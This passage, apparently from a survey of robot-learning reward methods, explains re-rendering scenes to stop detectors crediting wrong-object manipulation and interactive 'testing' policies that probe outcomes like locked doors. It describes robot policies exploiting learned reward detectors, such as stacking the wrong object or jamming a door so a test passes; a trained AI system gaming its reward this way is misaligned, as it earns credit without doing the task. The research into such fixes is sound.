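Cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated collection and fell by 4.5 on a collection of real bin-picking attempts. On the assembly recordings, where a loose connection can look the same as a tight one even up close, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

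### Putting the other objects back before scoring

The re-rendered reward deals with a more specific error, in which a detector gives credit for moving an object the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues store the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores. After the attempt, the software returns every unnamed object to its starting position in these stored states, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer but the instruction named a different object, the new images show the upper drawer at its starting position, so the arm appears to have achieved nothing.

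In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 ± 3.7 points, about the same as with the completion signal.

The researchers then ran the three drawer policies on the real arm for 40 trials each. Wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 points. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%. These trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

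Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the final state again without moving any objects back still left 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts, so the extra rendering didn't cause the improvement. A simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawers. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, and training on the rule cut successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

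The method needs no labels for success, but it does need a simulator that can restore and render past states, and a list of the objects each instruction names. A robot that trains entirely in the real world has no saved simulator states to restore. The repair also doesn't address near misses with the correct object, such as a cube held just above the block. And since the detector is never shown unnamed objects out of place, the reward can't discourage the robot from knocking over a glass on the way to the target.

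### Letting the robot test the result

Some outcomes can't be seen in any still image. A bottle with a slightly loose cap looks the same as one with a tight cap, but turning it upside down shows the difference. In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) trained robots to find such tests themselves. A second policy, which they call an interactive reward function, tests the result by acting on the objects after the first policy has attempted the task.

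The user supplies real examples of success that the robot can handle, such as several properly locked doors, instead of photographs. Training then runs as follows:

1. VICE trains an image classifier D and a first version of the task policy.
2. The task policy makes a number of attempts, and the software keeps the resulting arrangements of objects as examples of failure.
3. The testing policy starts from either a success example or one of these failures. It earns reward when its actions lead to a final image that D classifies correctly.
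4. The task policy trains again. At the end of each attempt the testing policy acts, and the task policy's final reward is D(image before the test) + λ · D(image after the test). At earlier steps the reward is D alone.

Suppose D gives a locked door 0.97 and a closed but unlocked door 0.95. If the testing policy has learned to pull, the unlocked door opens and its score falls to 0.02, while the locked door stays at 0.97. With λ = 10, the final reward is 10.67 for the locked door and 1.15 for the unlocked one. Huang and colleagues note that λ must be large enough to have a substantial effect.

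The tests covered three tasks. A simulated hand had to lock a door whose latch the camera couldn't see, and a simulated arm had to stack three identical-looking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom. On a real robot, a hand with nine joints had to turn a valve until it was tight. The method greatly improved performance and outperformed even methods that had demonstrations or carefully engineered rewards.

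The testing policy uses the same observations as the task policy, so it can still be used after training. The robot can attempt the task, test the result, and continue if the result fails the test. This could suit assembly, where the detectors in the 2026 benchmark did little better than chance from images alone.

The test takes extra time and can damage a good result, for example by toppling a stable tower. It can also miss failures that the task policy learns later, because the failure examples come from an early version of that policy and the published procedure doesn't update the testing policy afterwards. If the task policy later learns to jam the door shut without locking it, a pull won't open the door, and the detector will accept the attempt.
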